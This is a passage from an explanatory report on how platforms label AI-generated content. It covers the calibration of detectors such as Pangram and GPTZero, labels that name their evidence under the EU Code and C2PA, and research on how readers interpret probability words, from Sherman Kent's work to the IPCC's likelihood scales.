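Detectors have improved greatly since then. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) collects accuracy claims from two leading companies, 99.98% for Pangram's detection of AI text and 99.39% for GPTZero. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran both tools on 200 human-written texts from a benchmark, and neither made an error. That is encouraging, but a tool with a true false positive rate of 1.5% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no errors on 200 texts. The benchmark is also public, so developers may have tuned their tools on similar material.

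GPTZero classes a document as AI, mixed or human and adds a confidence level of low, medium or high, according to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), a study of almost 7,500 applications to a public policy master's programme. False positives on essays from before ChatGPT rose when the researchers accepted lower confidence levels. The levels are therefore in the right order, but this doesn't show what probability "medium" stands for.

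Pangram has moved away from probability words. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, used its second version, whose labels included "Unlikely AI", "Possibly AI", "Likely AI" and "Highly Likely AI" as well as "Mixed". To get a consistent scale, they grouped "Mixed", "Possibly AI" and "Likely AI", which combined articles AI had probably written in full with articles it had partly written. Version 4.1 labels a text human, mixed or AI, so its middle label describes the make-up of the text. *Frontier models need only one text* had to turn these labels back into a yes or a no, and counted AI-assisted passages as half AI.

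Developers need separate scales for whether a machine wrote a text and how much of it a machine wrote. *SnapJudge* (2026), a project on detecting AI in mathematical papers, trained one model to judge whether a person or a machine wrote a proof, and another to estimate, on a five-step scale, how much of a page AI had written.

Grades can also look more reliable than they are. Russell and colleagues took 500 articles that Pangram had placed in its top two AI grades and 500 from its two human grades, and ran GPTZero on all of them. GPTZero classified 108 of the first group as human and 10 of the second as AI or mixed, a total of 118 disagreements. If both tools had been 99% accurate on these articles, they could have disagreed on at most about 20. At least one was much less reliable on newspaper articles than the advertised figures suggest, even on articles that Pangram had not graded as doubtful.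 Both tools now have newer versions.

### Are the grades calibrated?

The editor and the driver could rely on the 70% figure only because the example assumed it was calibrated. Researchers test calibration by sorting results into groups with similar stated confidence. They compare each group's average confidence with the share of results that were right, and average the gaps to get the expected calibration error. An error of 0.10 means stated confidence was off by about ten percentage points on average.

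Two recent studies measured how closely the stated confidence of AI-text detectors matches their accuracy. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) tested small classifiers that work from a language model's internal activations. Their calibration error was 0.01 or less on scientific abstracts, Reddit posts, Yelp reviews and news from one benchmark. A conventional detector did about as well except on the reviews, where its error was 0.033. *AGENT-X* (2025) found an error of 0.10 when a general-purpose language model rated its own confidence, and 0.09 after an attempted correction. These results suggest that a trained detector can produce trustworthy probabilities on a benchmark, but that a chatbot's claim to be 80% sure a text is AI-written needs caution, at least for the models of that time. Neither study tested the confidence levels that commercial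 tools or Chinese platforms show their users.

Janga and Zhan explain how a detector calibrated on one kind of text becomes inaccurate on another. Many detectors average a score over all the tokens in a passage. This average varies more in short passages, so more short human passages cross the cut-off by chance. If the average for human text stays the same at every length, a cut-off that wrongly flags 1% of human passages at 200 tokens will flag 1 − Φ(2.33 × √(n/200)) of them at n tokens, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 2.33 is the cut-off in standard deviations. The result is 5% at 100 tokens and 12% at 50.

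They then tested real detectors with the cut-off set to flag 5% of 200-token human texts. Binoculars compares how predictable a passage is to two language models, while the log-likelihood detector uses one model's estimate of how probable the words are.

| Passage length in tokens | Human texts flagged by Binoculars | Human texts flagged by log-likelihood | AI texts Binoculars caught with a cut-off reset for each length |
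|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 3.4% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 5.8% | 59.1% |

On short passages, Binoculars flagged text as machine-made too readily, as the formula predicts. Log-likelihood didn't flag it readily enough, because human text scores lower on that measure when the passage is short. A platform therefore can't simply tell users to discount results on short posts, since the direction of the error depends on the detector.

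Setting a separate cut-off for each length brought the average false positive rate back to 5%, but only across the whole mixture of texts. At 50 tokens, the log-likelihood detector wrongly flagged 13.2% of human-written Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news passages. A label with a 5% false positive rate would have been badly wrong for both groups. The detectors in this test are free tools that need no training and are much weaker than the commercial ones, but any tool calibrated on a mixture can have the same fault.

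Janga and Zhan propose that a detector abstain when it is likely to miss too many AI passages. For each text length, they estimate the share of AI passages that the detector catches. If even an optimistic estimate falls below a chosen floor, the user sees "insufficient evidence at this length". With a floor of 80%, all three detectors they tested abstained at every length up to 200 tokens. With a floor of 50%, only Binoculars gave verdicts, and only at 200 tokens. They estimate that the log-likelihood detector would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of AI passages, far more than most social media posts contain.

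Image detectors have a similar problem when the test images differ from the training images. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) found that they then systematically mistook fakes for real pictures, because the old cut-off no longer fitted. Adding one learned correction to every score improved accuracy substantially, but it left the ranking of the images unchanged, so it couldn't fix the poorer ranking that Yu and colleagues found. Partial edits are also harder to detect. OCPL cites a test in which commercial detectors scored 91% on fully generated images but 55% when AI had changed only part of a genuine one. A confidence figure that is correct for fully generated images would be much too high for a photograph like the one with the missing vehicles.

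Recalibrating a weak detector makes its confidence grades more accurate but less informative. If its scores barely separate fakes from photographs, calibrated probabilities will all be close to the base rate. For example, if 10% of the pictures in a feed are machine-made, a label giving every picture a 10% chance of being machine-made would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help viewers tell which ones are.

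To calibrate its grades on its own feed, a platform would need a sample of posts whose origin it knows. Chinese platforms could use confirmed AI posts as part of this sample, hiding the metadata from their detector and checking how it scores them. Photographs with a camera's signed metadata could supply some of the human-made posts. But such a sample would leave out posts by people who strip the marks and disguise the output. The grades would be most accurate for files from people who co-operate, and most of those files can be identified without a detector.

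## The case for stating what the check found

A platform that can't calibrate its grades could leave them out and tell viewers what it found. One label might read "The uploader declared AI use", another "Our checker found a Google watermark" and another "Detection software flagged this picture". Viewers would then decide for themselves how much the evidence proves.

TikTok adopted a label of this kind in 2023. It required people to mark the AI content they posted, and the trade site Social Media Today reported that the posts then carried the tag "Creator labeled as AI-generated". Meta's label is less clear about the source because it reads "AI info" whether Meta's systems find a signal that AI created the content or the uploader declares it. If the signal shows only that AI modified the content, viewers have to open the post's options menu to find out. Even if the editing tool had left a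 readable signal in the fire-hazard photograph, most people scrolling past would not have seen a label.

### Why leave out the probability

A statement of evidence, such as "Detection software flagged this picture", stays true wherever the picture appears, while a probability calibrated for one pool of content can be badly wrong in another. The platform therefore doesn't have to estimate a base rate. Readers are also unlikely to mistake the statement for a claim about how much of the picture AI changed, as they might with "70% AI".

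Naming the evidence also helps people decide what to do next. Someone who learns that a picture carries a Google watermark can run it through Google's checker, and someone who learns that software flagged it can search for an earlier copy. Naming the evidence helps the person under suspicion too. When Xiaohongshu marked Shuixing's illustration as "may contain AI", the label didn't show whether the doubt came from a person, a file record or a program. If the label had attributed the flag to software, other illustrators would at least have known it was an automated guess.

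WITNESS (2026), an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, objects to any sorting of content into AI and not AI. In its comments on a draft of the EU Code, it favours describing a work's "recipe", because people and AI tools contribute to a work in no fixed order. If a person took a photograph, a phone sharpened it and an AI tool then edited it, a list of those steps has a clear meaning, but "60% likely to be AI" does not.

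Starling Lab (2026), a Stanford group that works on authenticating digital records, proposes a label similar to a nutrition label. One example states that an image draws on 47 photographs, which supply about 60% of the visible content. Another reads "Depth estimation enhanced with AI. No content generation tools used." The proposed label also has a place for confidence indicators, so it can name the evidence and state a degree of certainty.

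### What the EU Code requires

Measure 2.3 of the EU Code makes part of this idea a duty for the AI providers that sign it, by requiring each result to include the technique behind it. Bontcheva and colleagues distinguish metadata, watermarks, forensic detection and other techniques. If the mark holds further information, the checking tool must report that too. Another measure encourages providers to record the type of operation their system performed, such as object removal. If the provider of the tool that erased the vehicles from the fire-hazard photograph had followed this advice, and the record had survived, a checker would have had to report the object removal.

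The drafters recommend showing such detail in tiers, and C2PA, the body behind Content Credentials, has described four levels in its guidance for designers:

| Level | What the viewer sees |
|---|---|
| 1 | A sign that provenance data is present, and whether it passes the cryptographic check |
| 2 | A summary of how the item came to its current state |
| 3 | All the relevant provenance data |
| 4 | Every signature and trust signal, in a separate tool for investigators |

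A viewer who stops at the first level learns that a valid record exists, but not whether it describes a camera or an image generator. Naming the evidence therefore helps viewers judge the picture only once they reach the summary on the second level.

Measure 2.3 covers checking tools. A different part of the Code covers people who publish deep fakes. It prescribes an icon with the letters "AI" and encourages a further layer that reads "modified" or "generated" and describes the change, such as an altered face. The icon is the publisher's own declaration, though nothing in its design shows this. Bontcheva and colleagues explain that the disclosure should inform people about whether content is artificial in origin, not whether it is trustworthy. Experiments suggest that viewers don't distinguish between the two.

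### What people take from the wording

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. The post had no label, a process label describing how the image was made, a harm label warning that it could mislead, or a mixture of the two.

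In the October experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), and a "manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27. In December, a label that combined AI origin with a warning lowered belief by 0.34. The plain AI label had almost no effect on whether people said they would share the post, with estimates of −0.04 and −0.07 that the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

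People also rated how much each label had helped them. The AI label did its job of explaining how the content was made, scoring well above the harm label. But in December people also rated it a better guide to whether the content was true than the harm label, which warned that the image could mislead. They had treated a statement about origin as a judgment about truth. That inference led them to the right conclusion in this experiment because every image was misleading, but it would be wrong for an openly generated illustration of a true story.

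These labels stated the origin as a fact and didn't explain how the platform knew it. The "false" label in the October experiment came closest to naming its evidence, because it referred to a review by independent fact-checkers. It lowered belief by 0.23, but the word "false" may account for most of that drop. A statement of authorship may matter even less for written arguments. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested policy messages on 1,601 Americans and found them about as persuasive whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author.

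Readers respond to descriptions of how much AI contributed. In *Are all uses of AI created equal?* (2026), Merle, Schneider and Krueger report a 2025 experiment in which 415 Americans read a short fashion story, laid out as a Reuters article or a post on a company blog. On a seven-point scale, readers rated the story's credibility at 5.03 when a label near the headline read "AI-influenced", 4.41 when it read "AI-assisted" and 3.85 when it read "AI-generated". The label made no reliable difference to how they rated the publisher.

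The story also had a footnote explaining what each of the three terms meant, which a social feed would rarely include. Even with the footnote, 53 of the 500 recruits couldn't identify the label they had just seen, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. Nobody read the story without a label, so the results don't show whether "AI-influenced" made it any less credible.

### Declared by the uploader or flagged by software

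Both of those experiments varied what the label claimed, whereas LeeYouk and Karahalios (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, varied the evidence behind the claim. They built a mock social feed that showed "Disclosed by Uploader" when the person posting had declared AI use, and "Possible AI Involvement" when a detector had flagged an undeclared image. Clicking the label opened the details, including any account of how and why the uploader had used AI. A panel on the detector gave its measured accuracy, its training data and a confidence percentage. The feed therefore gave both the evidence and a degree of certainty, though users had to click to see the percentage.

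Fifteen American viewers looked at nine posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Three showed original photographs, three showed fully generated images and three showed partly generated ones. Uploaders had declared four of the six AI images, and the detector had flagged the other two. The paper gives viewers' average ratings, out of five, for five of the six:

| Image | Label | Detector's confidence | Trust that the image was authentic | Comfort with the disclosure |
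|---|---|---|---|---|
| World leaders together | Disclosed by Uploader | 92% | 1.73 | 3.53 |
| An airstrike that hadn't happened | Disclosed by Uploader | 98% | 2.47 | 3.40 |
| Graves, in an edited photograph | Disclosed by Uploader | 51% | 3.47 | 3.87 |
| Tehran | Possible AI Involvement | 54% | 2.07 | 3.13 |
| Strike on a radar station | Possible AI Involvement | 51% | 1.80 | 3.27 |

Viewers could approve of a disclosure and still distrust the picture. In 26 of 135 ratings, they scored the disclosure high and the image low, which is a sensible response to an honest label on an invented scene. In a later set of ratings, they rated the credibility of the fully generated example at 1.53, the partly generated one at 2.33 and the photograph at 4.27.

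The table can't show whether a declaration and a software flag affect trust differently. Both flagged images scored low, but so did the declared picture of world leaders, and the images differed in subject and plausibility. No group saw the same posts without labels or with the labels swapped.

Of the 15 viewers, 14 agreed that they understood the difference between content the creator had declared and content the detector had flagged. But they were rating their own understanding, and they weren't always good judges of what they knew. They had put their AI literacy at 4.07 out of 5, yet when each of them looked at three AI-generated images before the main task, they recognised only 27 out of 45. The survey also asked which of the nine posts involved AI, which would have better tested whether they had read the labels correctly, but the paper doesn't report the answers.

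One viewer's comments suggest how technical details can fail to inform people. After reading the names Synthbuster and Semi-Truths in the record, the viewer admitted not knowing how they worked but said the system seemed very confident. The technical description meant nothing to this person, who relied instead on the impression of confidence. That impression was a poor guide, because both flagged images scored just above the detector's 50% cut-off.

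A label can accurately report what the uploader said and still mislead. LeeYouk and Karahalios gave 15 content creators three images each, with notes explaining how AI had contributed, and asked them to fill in the disclosures. For the fully AI-generated image of an airstrike, nine chose "scene simulation". Others chose milder descriptions, such as "visual enhancement", and one chose "audio cleanup" for a still image. Only six marked nearly the whole picture as AI-made. "Disclosed by Uploader" would have been true of all of these posts. LeeYouk and Karahalios also warn that a dishonest uploader could gain credibility by admitting to removing a small object from a fully generated image.

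### Can readers judge the strength of the evidence?

A label that names its evidence leaves viewers the hardest step, deciding whether to believe the flag, and for that they need some idea of the check's error rates. LeeYouk and Karahalios tested their detector on 400 images, so the base-rate formula can give the share of its flags that would be correct if one item in ten were machine-made. The watermark row uses the rates assumed in the earlier watermark example.

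| What the label states | Machine-made items with this result | Human-made items with this result | Chance that the item is machine-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker found a watermark | 50% | 0.1% | 98% |
| Software flagged it, in a test on fully generated images | 73% | 3% | 73% |
| Software flagged it, in a test on AI-edited photographs | 35% | 6% | 39% |

The same program would attach the same words to both kinds of image, although its flag is probably right for one and probably wrong for the other. The tests on circulating images showed even larger differences between programs, and "Detection software flagged this" could describe a flag from any of them.

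The table has no row for an uploader's declaration because these studies didn't measure how often people falsely declare AI use. A declaration is presumably stronger evidence than a software flag, and China's labelling rules treat it that way, but a viewer could easily trust software over a stranger's word.

Defenders of this approach can fairly reply that the platform doesn't know the true probability either, and that a label could include the tool's error rate, such as "This software wrongly flags about 6 in 100 genuine photographs". That would tell viewers much more than the finding alone, but it would put numbers back in the label, and viewers would still have to allow for how rare machine-made pictures are.

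Researchers could show different people the same picture with a declaration, a watermark finding, a software flag or a stated probability, chosen at random, and ask how likely it is that AI made the picture. The answers would show whether people rank the evidence correctly and whether they judge more accurately with the first three than with a stated probability. None of the experiments here did this. They also don't show how many people would open a second layer of detail unprompted, because the viewers in *Unspectacular Feed* worked from a checklist that told them to open it.

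The EU Code doesn't settle the matter. Under Measure 3.1, a checking system counts as effective when people can access and understand its results. Bontcheva and colleagues require a user-based assessment but set no numerical standard and leave studies with panels of ordinary people optional. Signatories also have until 2 February 2027 to make their checking tools work together, so one query could soon return findings from several companies. For the fire-hazard photograph, the result might be "No metadata, no watermark, flagged by detection software". A viewer could count that as two findings against AI and one in favour, even though the missing metadata and watermark are almost worthless as evidence.

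## Do people read probability words as they were meant?

A hedged label is useful only if viewers take its wording to mean roughly what the platform meant. In the flooded street example, the editor and the driver could each choose correctly because the label gave a number, 70%. If it had said "Likely AI-generated" instead, each would have had to turn the word back into a probability. Intelligence agencies have struggled with this problem since the 1950s, and psychologists have since measured how people misread such words, in experiments using forecasts, medical statements and wheels of chance. The label experiments described earlier reported belief, credibility and trust, not the probability people attach to a hedge, so applying the older findings to "Possibly AI-generated" is an inference.

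### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

*Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) gives the classic example of a probability phrase being misread. In March 1951 the board that prepared National Intelligence Estimates for the US government, on which Sherman Kent sat, concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the board had in mind. Kent's own estimate was about 65:35 in favour of an attack, which startled the chairman, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all approved the wording, and their odds ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

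Kent was troubled that the writers had misled their readers, and even more troubled that they had misunderstood one another. People choosing a label at a company could misunderstand one another in the same way. An engineer might approve "Possibly AI-generated" thinking it means that a score passed the cut-off, while a lawyer might approve it thinking it means that nobody can rule AI out.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded with a table of odds. They began with 11 phrases, decided that the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support, and cut the list to five, each with a range of odds. They reserved "possible" for things that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody can estimate. Kent's example is a race with ten horses, in which it is possible that any of them will win, including one with three legs. He wanted writers never to attach an adjective to "possible",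 because "serious possibility" hints at odds without giving them.

The table never became an official standard. Kent called its opponents "poets" because they thought that writing about uncertain matters could convey only a general sense. But he granted them one strong point, that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chose the word. Many users would likewise miss the precise meaning of "possibly" even if a platform defined it on a help page.

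Even people who wanted fixed definitions chose different ones. The military's photo-interpreters graded their identifications as "suspect", "possible" or "probable". They used "possible" when the evidence made one reading of a site more likely than the others they had considered, and "suspect" when it was too weak for that. China's labelling rules likewise rank "may be" above "suspected". A reader who followed Kent would take "Possibly AI-generated" to give no odds, while a photo-interpreter would take it to mean that AI was the most likely explanation considered.

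Kent also noticed that writers stack hedges. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, then "we believe it is likely" should mean about 56%. Kent thought that almost nobody intends this, and that "likely" alone should set the odds. A label such as "Our systems suspect that this may contain AI" similarly leaves viewers unsure whether to count "suspect" and "may" as one hedge or two.

*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion article by Wark, reports a survey in which 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers chose a percentage for each of 41 expressions. Wark counted an expression as agreed on if at least 70% of the answers fell within 10 points of the most common one. The table compares the analysts' answers with Kent's figures.

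| Expression | Kent's figure | Analysts' most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain(ly) | 93%, give or take 6 | 90% | 99% |
| Probable, probably | 75%, give or take 12 | 75% | 90% |
| Likely | Same as "probable" | 70% | 83% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take 10 | 20% | 85% |
| Unlikely | Same as "probably not" | 20% | 80% |
| Possible, possibly | No odds | 50% | 53% |
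| Serious possibility | Not allowed | 60% | 49% |

In Wark's informal survey, analysts broadly agreed about "likely" and "unlikely". "Possibly", a natural choice for a cautious label, was one of the expressions on which analysts and policy officers agreed least. The analysts' answers ranged from about 10% to 80%, and the policy officers' answers varied at least as much. Policy officers, who acted on the reports, also tended to give lower numbers for the same expressions than the analysts who wrote them, so they saw somewhat less risk in the reports. People who disliked putting numbers on words may not have replied, but if so, the true disagreement was probably larger.

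### How much readers differ

Answers can vary this much because each reader has an exact but different number in mind, or because each reader has only a rough idea. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) found a way to measure both in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*. They showed participants pairs of spinners, on which a larger coloured area meant a higher chance, and asked which spinner a word such as "doubtful" or "likely" described better, and by how much.

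The researchers used these judgments to work out a curve, called a membership function, for each person and each word. It gives every probability a value from 0 (the word doesn't fit at all) to 1 (it fits perfectly). One person's curve for "likely" might be 0 at a 30% chance, rise to 1 at 75% and dip near 100%, where "almost certain" fits better. To check that the curves captured real meanings, the researchers then showed people one spinner and had them choose the better of two words for it. The curves predicted those choices well. They differed greatly from person to person, but each person's were stable.

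*A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) gives the lowest and highest chance that people in the same research thought a word could stand for. The typical person's range was about 10 percentage points wide for "almost certain" and more than 50 points wide for "possible". So "possible" is vague to each reader, and its meaning also varies between readers.

The shape of the curve also varies. In a later experiment, about a quarter of the curves showed "unlikely" fitting best near zero and steadily less well as the probability rose, while two-thirds peaked at some higher probability. If people read labels the same way, some viewers would take "Unlikely to be AI-generated" to mean "almost certainly not", while others would still have real doubt.

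Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019, *Verbal probabilities*) tested 924 members of the public, just over half of them in Australia. Each person read eight sentences from US intelligence reports and gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability that the writers meant by "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". The average best estimate was 73% for "likely" and 29% for "unlikely", both within ten points of the analysts' usual answers. But individual answers had a standard deviation of 13 points for "likely" and 21 for "unlikely".

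That variation matters for the driver in the flood example, who should ignore the picture only if the chance that it is fake exceeds 80%. If readings of "likely" follow a bell curve with this average and spread, about three drivers in ten would take the word to mean more than 80%. They would dismiss a picture that the platform rated at 70% and risk driving into a flood. The news editor, whose threshold is 5%, would hold the picture back on almost any reading. Vague words therefore do the most harm to people whose threshold is close to the probability the platform means.

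### Words, numbers or both

Wintle and colleagues also tested whether an official definition helps. A US intelligence standard gives each expression a range, such as 55–80% for "likely". They randomly assigned people to see the word alone, with a link to the table of ranges, with its range shown when they moved the mouse over it, or with its range in brackets after it.

Each answer's score was the overlap between the reader's range and the official one, divided by the total span of the two. If a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range was 5–20%, the ranges shared 10 of 19 points, for a score of 53%.

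| Where the official range appeared | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a pop-up under the mouse | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

The link and the pop-up achieved little, mainly because people didn't use them. Only 47% of the people with the link opened the table, and on average they opened it for two sentences out of eight. Only 46% of those with the pop-up reported using it, although the instructions had pointed it out. This is a problem for layered labels, such as C2PA's four levels of detail. People scrolling through a feed presumably have less reason to look things up than survey participants, so most of them would see only the word if the percentage were behind a click.

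Another experiment added a group that saw only numbers. Its 1,202 participants, from Canada and the United States, read an invented forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast used NATO's "likely" or "unlikely", the range NATO assigns to the word (60–90% for "likely", 10–40% for "unlikely"), or both. The share of people whose best estimate fell inside the range was 40% among those who saw only the word, 69% among those who saw only the range, and 69% among those who saw both.

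The typical reader who saw only words put both "likely" and "unlikely" close to 50%. More than a third of these readers answered almost exactly 50%, compared with 9% of those who saw words and numbers and 6% of those who saw numbers. Many who answered this way may have meant "I don't know". Without their answers, the typical estimates for both words moved into NATO's ranges. About one in ten readers in the words-only group gave 50% as their lowest, best and highest estimates. They were no worse at arithmetic than the rest, and may not translate probability words into numbers at all.

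The two experiments gave different results on how well people understand "likely" without a number, perhaps because the second gave each person a single sentence about a frightening event. In both, showing a number brought readers much closer to the sender's meaning. But both measured agreement with a range that somebody had already defined. If a platform's detector isn't calibrated for its own feed, the platform has no sound range to print, and a precise number would only give everyone the same wrong figure.

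### How the setting changes a word

The US National Weather Service lets its forecasters use the word "chance" for rain only when the probability is between 30% and 50%. Wallsten and Budescu describe an experiment that asked professional forecasters to interpret the same word in medical statements. On average, they took a "chance" that a twisted ankle was sprained rather than broken to mean 39%, and a "chance" of life-threatening effects from a flu shot to mean 18%. Sprains are common and deadly reactions to a flu shot are rare, so the forecasters had let the base rate of the event affect how they read the word. People also gave a higher number to "probable" snow in the North Carolina mountains when the forecast was for December than when it was for October. Readings of neutral words such as "possible" also rose strongly with the base rate.

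Viewers would probably do the same with labels. Someone who believes most dramatic pictures online are fake would read "Possibly AI-generated" as a higher chance than someone who thinks fakes are rare. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the platform meant. If the label means only that a detector flagged the picture, viewers ought to allow for how common machine-made pictures are, as the base-rate formula does. If the platform has already allowed for this, viewers who do so again would be counting it twice.

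In the earlier example, one post in ten was machine-made and 68% of the detector's flags were correct. Suppose the platform turns this 68% into the word "likely". The 68% already accounts for how few posts are machine-made, but a viewer who treats the word as fresh evidence would adjust for this again and estimate a probability of about 19%. Viewers can't tell from the phrase "Likely AI-generated" whether that adjustment has already been made.

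The seriousness of an event also affects how people read probability words. *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990), by the psychologists Weber and Hilton, examined medical forecasts. According to *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, participants judged what number a doctor had in mind when using the same words, such as "slight chance", about warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer. On average, people read the words as higher probabilities when the condition was more serious. Base rates alone would produce the opposite pattern, since serious illnesses tend to be rarer.

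Wallsten and Budescu note that the effects of severity and rarity are hard to separate because the two are linked, and that cancer patients in another study responded similarly whether the side effect was illness or death. Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating Environmental Risks*, later ran three studies designed to vary severity without changing the base rate, and still found a systematic effect of severity.

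If the effect extends to AI labels, people will read the same hedge as a stronger accusation on a picture of an airstrike than on a picture of a birthday cake, because being fooled about an airstrike matters more. The hedge would then do less to protect a witness who filmed a real atrocity on an ordinary phone than someone who photographed a cake, even though the witness needs that protection more.

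Printing a number reduces this problem but may not remove it. In *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70% — right?*, Windschitl and Weber gave people experts' numerical forecasts and found that the context still changed how certain the events seemed. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* gives the example of people who had imagined a trip to Calcutta and later remembered a higher numerical risk of malaria than people who had imagined a trip to Honolulu. A viewer who reads "70%" under a picture from a war zone might similarly get a stronger impression than one who reads it under a holiday photograph.

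### Words that point toward or away from an outcome

Two phrases can describe the same probability and still lead people to different decisions. Teigen and Brun (2003) divide probability phrases into positive ones, such as "probable" and "possible", which direct attention to the outcome happening, and negative ones, such as "not certain" and "doubtful", which direct attention to it not happening. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when its effectiveness was described as "some possibility" as when it was described as "quite uncertain", although a control group had given the two phrases the same numerical probabilities.

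*Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review, compares choosing a probability phrase to calling a glass half full or half empty. People tend to describe a glass as partly full if somebody was filling it, and as partly empty if it used to be fuller, so a listener can reasonably infer from the wording which of these happened. Listeners may similarly infer from a probability phrase what the speaker thinks they should do. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words conveyed implicit recommendations more clearly than they conveyed probabilities, and that numbers did the opposite.

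A platform that puts the chance of AI origin at 30% could honestly print any of these labels:

| Label | What it draws attention to |
|---|---|
| Possibly AI-generated | Reasons to think that AI made it |
| Not confirmed as AI-generated | Reasons to think that AI did not make it |
| Not certain to be a real photograph | Reasons to doubt that it is a photograph |
| 30% chance of AI generation | The probability |

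If the result of the medical experiment carries over, the first and third labels should make viewers more suspicious than the second, even if everyone attaches the same probability to all three. Someone who reads "Possibly AI-generated" might start looking for odd fingers and garbled lettering, and ordinary compression can make a genuine photograph look strange enough to seem to confirm the suspicion. A platform could therefore communicate the right probability and still cast suspicion on an innocent photographer.

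Reversing the wording creates the opposite problem. In a note to the essay, Kent observes that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but that calling it "unlikely" will probably sound much more negative than the writer intends. He thought writers could avoid this only by using more words, which is difficult on a small label. Labelling a picture "unlikely to be AI-generated" might therefore lead viewers to treat it as genuine even if three in ten pictures with that label are AI-generated. Wintle and colleagues also found that people disagreed more about the numerical meaning of negative phrases than of positive ones.

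### Why senders choose words and receivers want numbers

People generally prefer to give their own uncertain judgments in words and to receive other people's in numbers. Wallsten and Budescu report that a 1990 study by Erev and Cohen found this among basketball experts who predicted events in coming games and the people who made decisions based on the predictions. Of the decision makers, 47% held both preferences. In a later survey of 442 students, 65% preferred to express uncertainty in words, 70% preferred to receive it in numbers, and 35% had both preferences. Almost nobody wanted the reverse. People who favoured words called them easier, more natural and more personal, and those who favoured numbers called them more precise.

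*Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?* found that people used words more for uncertainty that comes from their own lack of knowledge, and numbers more for uncertainty that comes from how often something happens. The difference shrank greatly when the information was equally precise in both cases, which suggests that people choose words largely because what they know is vague.

By this reasoning, a platform would tend to write "Possibly AI-generated", while its viewers would prefer a percentage. The platform can measure a detector's error rates in a test and give those as numbers, but its knowledge of its own feed is vaguer. Wallsten and Budescu would consider a vague word reasonable for a vague opinion. They also found that people reason about as accurately in words as in numbers, at least when each person uses their own vocabulary. Misunderstandings arise when someone else has to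 interpret those words.

Erev, Wallsten and Neal found in a 1991 experiment that vague messages can help a group because people act on them in different ways, which makes it more likely that somebody acts correctly. If a picture were labelled "Possibly AI-generated", some viewers might search for an earlier copy while others believed the picture or scrolled past, and the searchers could warn the rest. That only helps if the searchers report what they find before the picture does harm.

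Vague words also make a sender hard to hold to account. Kent complained that intelligence writers looked for expressions, such as "serious possibility", that seemed definite but relieved them of responsibility for the estimate. A platform that labels 1,000 pictures "70% likely to be AI-generated" has made a claim that outsiders can test. If investigators find that 600 of the pictures are genuine, the platform was wrong. It could have defended the label "Possibly AI-generated" whatever the investigators found.

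## What the climate panel's wording experiments showed

A platform could define its hedged labels by publishing a key that gives a probability range for each phrase. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations bodies set up to assess climate research, does this in its reports. Psychologists have repeatedly tested whether readers interpret the panel's phrases as the key defines them. These experiments are the closest thing to a trial of graded labels explained on a help page.

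### The panel's two scales

The panel's likelihood scale states how probable a finding is. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, give its seven phrases and their ranges:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Above 99% |
| Very likely | Above 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
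| Unlikely | Below 33% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Below 1% |

The panel's ranges overlap. "Likely" covers 66% to 100%, so an author who puts a finding at 95% may call it either "likely" or "very likely". Wintle and colleagues point out that readers wouldn't guess this, since the table could equally mean that "likely" stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins.

The panel also rates the basis for a finding on a confidence scale from "very low" to "very high". Its 2010 guidance tells authors to base the level on the quality and consistency of the evidence and the degree of agreement, and not to treat the level as a probability. For example, authors can have very high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and low confidence in a 90% figure from one small study. If they use a likelihood phrase without a confidence level, their confidence should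 be high or very high.

The panel's earlier guidance had blurred this distinction by assigning odds to confidence levels, so that "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. The panel later amended its guidelines, partly in response to the 2009 paper, according to Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I*.

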